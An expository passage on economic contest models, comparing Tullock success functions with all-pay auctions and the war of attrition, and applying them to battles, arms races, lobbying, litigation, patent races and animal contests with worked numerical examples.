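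Much of the apparent luck in these estimates may come from factors missing from the data. In *On the Production of Victory* (2002), Rotte and Schmidt studied battles from 1600 to 1973. In the results that Jia and Skaperdas reproduce, better leadership raised the attacker's chance of victory by 45 percentage points and better morale raised it by 27, while increasing the force ratio by one raised it by only about 5. The outcome is therefore much less uncertain to a general who knows that the enemy is badly led than to a researcher who only has data on troop numbers.

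### Lanchester's battles without luck

Frederick Lanchester's model of combat, published during the First World War, involves no luck. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other. With equally effective soldiers, the difference between the squares of the armies' sizes stays constant throughout the battle, a result known as Lanchester's square law. An army of 1,000 that fights 800 to the finish has 600 survivors, because 1,000² − 800² = 600².

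Lanchester's linear law describes battles in which soldiers cannot concentrate their fire, for example because they are fighting hidden guerrillas. Each army's losses then depend on the sizes of both armies, so two equally effective armies lose soldiers at the same rate. The army of 1,000 still beats the army of 800, but with only 200 survivors.

The stronger side wins for certain under either of Lanchester's laws, so Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's model as the limit of the Tullock function as r grows without bound. That limit is also the all-pay auction's rule, but the auction's winner would lose all 1,000 soldiers, while Lanchester's winner keeps the survivors.

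Hwang adds that Lanchester's equations only approximate a random process, and that the approximation is good when the armies are large and unevenly matched. Under the linear law with equal effectiveness, each casualty is equally likely to fall on either side. 10 soldiers then beat 8 about 69% of the time, but 1,000 beat 800 almost every time. The ratio is the same in both battles, so no single r can describe both a skirmish and a large battle fought in this way.

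### From soldiers to budgets

Military budgets are further removed from the battlefield, and their measured effect on victory is small. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, find that a 12% increase in a country's military spending goes with a 0.52% higher chance of victory, relative to an average of 61%. In other words, the chance rises from 61% to about 61.3%. (One passage of the paper attributes this effect to a 1% increase, but the regression results fit 12%.)

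If the other side's spending stayed the same, this would correspond to an r of about 0.12. It would be a mistake to use that number in a Tullock contest, because a national budget pays for many forces that never take part in the conflict, and rivals may respond to a military build-up with one of their own. The sample also leaves out wars that high spending deterred. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore regard the estimate as a lower bound. At the shortest horizon, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

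Budgets can also affect who competes. *State Capacity*, which draws on 374 battles in early modern Europe, argues that as money became critical to winning wars, cohesive states invested in their ability to raise it, while divided states dropped out of the competition. Similarly, in both models a weaker rival withdraws more often as the contest becomes more decisive.

### Why the estimates are fragile

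Commanders choose the size of their armies to suit the conditions they face, which can bias estimates of r. Suppose that r is really 1 and that a fortress triples the effect of every defender. A careful attacker brings three times as many soldiers as the defender has and wins half of the time. A researcher who sees only the headcounts would estimate that r is zero, meaning that a threefold advantage has no effect.

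The estimate of r can also be too high. Jia and Skaperdas note that a side which is losing badly may stop committing resources, so that it appears to have lost because it sent too few soldiers. They expect less of this in large battles than in small ones. They recommend dropping the affected observations and using instrumental variables, which are influences on army size that have no other connection with the outcome. Good instruments are hard to find in military history.

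Another problem is that the historians who rated morale and leadership for the main battle dataset knew who had won. Reiter and Stam, whose work Jia and Skaperdas discuss, reply that hindsight would have produced very strong correlations between the ratings and victory, and that they found few. But an effect of 45 percentage points for leadership is what one would expect if historians rated generals highly because they had won. It may also be unclear how to code the outcome of a war, since only about 30% of the conflicts in Benmelech and Monteiro's source have a recorded victor.

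Pooling several centuries of battles is also a problem because weapons change. Rotte and Schmidt divide the period since 1600 into seven technological eras, and a single r for all seven would be an average that might not describe any of them.

Studies of better-recorded contests have not settled which function is right either. Jia and Skaperdas cite a study of the 1986 National League baseball season that found little difference between the probit and logistic functions. The probit performed best in another comparison, which used data from professional basketball and also included the ratio form. Sport at least has clear winners and many repetitions. With a few hundred battles, an estimate of r can distinguish a very noisy contest from a fairly decisive one, but probably not much more.

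### Features that decide the choice

For most conflicts there is no estimate of decisiveness, so a modeller has to judge it from what is known about the fight. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls decisiveness a crucial determinant of the outcome in combat, redistributive politics, strikes, litigation and crime. A rough idea of decisiveness is often enough.

A good way to judge the role of luck is to ask how often a side wins when it spends twice as much as its rival. In a Tullock contest with r = 2, it wins four times out of five. If the true frequency is lower, the all-pay auction will give the wrong payoffs and usually the wrong total spending. If it is higher and there are only two rivals, the auction gives the right averages, even though the side that spends less still sometimes wins.

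Whether a small lead in spending is decisive affects the pattern of spending more than the average amount spent. This matters to a modeller concerned with the worst case, because total spending can come close to twice the prize only when a tiny lead is decisive.

A fixed consolation for the loser reduces the stakes but doesn't favour either model. If the land is worth 100 and the loser always keeps a corner worth 30, the claimants are fighting over 70, and together they spend 35 in a lottery contest or 70 on average in an all-pay auction. If a side can spend nothing and still have some chance of winning the whole prize, the conflict calls for a head start or a difference-form contest, which can also explain peace and submission.

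A Tullock contest with a low r probably suits conflicts over a prize that the rivals can divide in proportion to their efforts, such as a market or a budget. An indivisible prize is weaker evidence for an all-pay auction, because a Tullock contest can also represent a lottery with a single winner.

The number of active rivals is often the easiest feature to observe. If three rivals with clearly different stakes all spend substantial amounts, that is evidence against the basic all-pay auction, which predicts that the rival with the lowest stake will stay out. The evidence isn't conclusive, because private information or an advantage at low levels of spending can keep a third rival active in an all-pay auction too.

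### When the winner pays only the loser's bid

Both models assume that each side uses up everything it commits, win or lose. In a strike or a siege, however, the winner's losses stop when the loser gives up. The biologist John Maynard Smith formulated a game of this kind, the war of attrition, in which each rival decides how long to hold out and the more persistent one wins. This game is an all-pay auction in which the winner pays only the loser's bid.

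Suppose two equal rivals value the prize at 100 and each hour of conflict costs each of them 1. A rival is indifferent between quitting and staying another hour if there is a 1% chance that the other will quit in that hour. In the symmetric equilibrium, both therefore quit at a rate of 1% an hour, however long the conflict has already lasted. The probability that a rival is prepared to hold out for more than t hours is

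exp(−t/100)

Each side is prepared to hold out for 100 hours on average, twice the average bid in the all-pay auction. But the conflict ends when the first side quits, after 50 hours on average. Their combined losses therefore average 100, the full value of the prize, as in the all-pay auction.

The all-pay auction and the war of attrition differ in how extreme spending can get. Nobody in the all-pay auction spends more than the prize is worth, but in the war of attrition both sides do so in about 14% of conflicts. Neither side is making a mistake, because the hours already spent can't be recovered and one more hour is always just worth the risk.

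The game also has equilibria without any fighting. If everyone expects one side never to give in, the other does best to quit immediately, and the winner uses up no resources. Surrender is an ordinary outcome in this game, unlike in the two standard models.

When the rivals are unequal, the equilibrium in which both hold out strangely favors the weaker one. If they value the prize at 100 and 50, then to keep each other indifferent, the weaker rival must quit at a rate of 1% an hour and the stronger at 2%. The weaker rival therefore wins two-thirds of the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the all-pay auction. For a conflict between obviously unequal sides, immediate surrender by the weaker one seems a better prediction.

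### Battles, long wars and arms races

*Clausewitz on Auctions* (Häfner 2012) models each battle of a war as an all-pay auction with private values. For a single decisive battle, the estimates above support this choice in only one of the two periods. The auction gives the right averages when r is 3.42, but it is badly wrong for the seventeenth century, when r was 0.70 and an army half the size of its enemy still won 38% of the time. Private values don't solve this problem, because they make the result hard to predict in advance but the larger army still wins every battle. The auction also overstates the winner's losses if many of its soldiers survive to fight again.

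Häfner then places these battles in a tug-of-war and uses the result to justify a Tullock function for the war as a whole. A simpler calculation gives the same kind of function. Suppose a side wins the war once it is m battles ahead, and it wins each battle with odds of a to 1. Its odds of winning the war are then a^m to 1. If the battles are Tullock contests with exponent r, and each side's army is the same size in every battle, the war is a Tullock contest with exponent m × r.

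A war can therefore be much more decisive than its battles. If r = 0.70 in each battle and winning the war requires a three-battle lead, the war's exponent is 2.1. That is high enough for the auction's averages to apply if each side fixes its total outlay in advance. In practice, total outlay depends on how long the war lasts, and a side that falls behind may reduce its efforts. Still, a modeller shouldn't apply an exponent estimated from battles to a war.

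*On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2024) models the Pacific War as attrition and reproduces the broad pattern of shipping losses on both sides. It separates a military conclusion, where one side can no longer fight, from a political one, where a side quits. This distinction helps in choosing a success function. Lanchester's equations or a Tullock function suit a fight to exhaustion, while the war-of-attrition model suits a war that ends when a government decides that continuing is not worth it.

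*Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) uses the combined function to model arms races. Countries divide their resources between weapons and productive investment, and then settle or fight. A smooth function suits rivals who bargain according to their relative strength, because a slightly larger arsenal brings slightly better terms. The auction would apply only if a small lead let one side dictate all the terms. Unused weapons remain useful the following year, but neither standard model accounts for this.

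### Lobbying

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries derived the exclusion principle in a model of lobbying as an all-pay auction. This model suits lobbying for a prize only one side can have, such as a government facility, better than lobbying over a tariff, which an official can set anywhere between what the two sides want.

The choice of model affects advice about spending limits, because a limit can raise total spending in the all-pay auction but not in the lottery contest. An adviser could check how many groups with different stakes are active, and whether the biggest spender nearly always wins, before relying on the auction's prediction.

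Officials may also choose the contest rule. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Epstein and Nitzan in which a government cares about both the lobbyists' payoffs and their total spending. If the payoffs have less than a third of the weight, the government prefers an auction to simply favouring the side with more at stake. They add that it then also prefers the auction to any Tullock contest with r up to 1, but this is not true in general. For example, when the values are 100 and 25, a government that cares only about spending would choose the lottery contest, which raises 20, over the auction, which raises 15.6.

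### Litigation

Skaperdas and Vaidya's trial is a lottery contest if the judge rules for each side with the probability that it is right, and an all-pay auction if the judge always rules for the likelier side. The judge's initial belief acts as a handicap. With the simplest weights and an initial one-in-four chance that the plaintiff is right, the plaintiff wins the lottery version with probability

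E_p / (E_p + 3 × E_d)

where E_p and E_d are the amounts of evidence from the plaintiff and the defendant. In the auction version, the plaintiff wins only with more than three times as much evidence as the defendant.

For an ordinary civil case, a weighted Tullock contest seems the better choice, with the auction as a check. Civil courts usually ask which side is more likely to be right, which seems to favour the auction, but only if lawyers can predict how much evidence their money will buy and know what the judge thinks at the start. A witness who does badly under questioning also makes the outcome depend partly on luck.

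In the model, the side that is in the right also obtains more evidence for the same money. Whichever function a modeller uses should therefore give that side's spending more weight. Both standard models assume that each side pays its own costs, so their payoff formula is wrong if the loser has to pay the winner's legal fees.

### Patent races

Economists have modelled patent races in both ways. Jia and colleagues cite a model by Dasgupta that uses the all-pay auction and one by Loury that fits a Tullock function with an added constant. The constant has a natural meaning in Baye and Hoppe's version, where a firm's spending determines its chance of making the discovery in the next instant. With two firms, r = 1 and a discount rate of d, firm 1's expected payoff is

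V × x_1 / (x_1 + x_2 + d) − x_1

With V = 100 and d = 5, delay uses up about 9% of the prize's value, but each firm still spends 24.8, compared with 25 in the lottery contest. The lottery contest therefore approximates the firms' spending well, as long as discovery is a matter of chance and the firms are not too impatient.

The exponent cannot exceed 1 in this derivation because Baye and Hoppe assume that doubling a firm's budget at most doubles its rate of discovery. This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory testing compounds one after another. If engineers already know how to build the product and can reliably finish sooner with more money, the biggest spender wins and Dasgupta's model is a better fit.

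### Animal contests

The war of attrition suits animals that compete by displaying at each other until one leaves, because both spend time and energy until the loser gives up. Under Lanchester's linear law, the size of the losing force likewise determines both sides' losses, so when 1,000 fighters defeat 800 equally effective ones, each side loses 800.

In *What Determines the Duration of War*, Briffa (2014) compares animal contests with wars between states, since both involve restraint and decisions to give up. In both, it seems illogical for a weaker side to persist if it will eventually lose. Biologists infer what information the animals have from how the length of a fight varies with the opponents' power. If each animal knows only its own strength, the fight lasts until the loser reaches its limit. If they can assess each other, very uneven fights should end quickly. That pattern would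 be evidence against the simple war of attrition between equals and in favour of early surrender.

Fights between groups differ because numbers matter. Hwang cites work that applies Lanchester's laws to fire ants and to army ants, whose many small workers overwhelm larger prey. If many ants can attack one victim at once, the square law favours numbers over size. The all-pay rule is then a reasonable guide to which side wins, but not to the winning side's losses.

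### Keeping r low for convenience

Many published models restrict r to 1 or less. Jia and Skaperdas acknowledge that the reason is often technical, since the restriction guarantees a pure equilibrium. With two rivals, the restriction also ensures that total spending never exceeds half of the higher value and that neither side stays out. A reader may mistake these consequences of the restriction for findings about conflict.

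The restriction is defensible where returns diminish, as in the patent race. The seventeenth-century estimate of 0.70 satisfies it, but the Second World War estimate does not. For two rivals in a contest that decisive, the all-pay auction's formulas are as convenient as the Tullock contest's.

The technical reason does not always apply. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates 10,000 individuals on a grid who cooperate, exploit cooperators or fight, and uses a Tullock function to decide the fights. Each individual invests a fixed fraction of its resources in fighting and copies successful neighbours, so the simulation would run at any r. The main results still concentrate on r below 1, with higher values in an appendix. The appendix may be more relevant to fights that the larger animal nearly always wins.

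The auction's convenience when values are private can likewise tempt a modeller to ignore luck that plainly exists.

### Choosing and checking a model

A modeller can first check that both sides pay their full outlays, then choose the function that fits most of the features above. It also helps to solve the model again under the other function and, if possible, at a few values of r in between. The modeller should report which conclusions change.

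Suppose the claim in a lawsuit is worth 100 to one side and 40 to the other. Total spending is similar in the two models, at 28.6 in the lottery contest and 28 in the auction. It is higher between these extremes, reaching 32.6 when r is about 1.3, but an estimate of around 30 is still reasonable for any r of 1 or more.

The weaker side's decision to sue depends on r much more than the legal bill does. The weaker side's expected payoff is 3.3 in the lottery contest and zero in the auction. If filing costs 2, it should sue only when r is below about 1.1. An adviser who doesn't know r could therefore predict the legal bill fairly well but could not tell the weaker side whether to sue.
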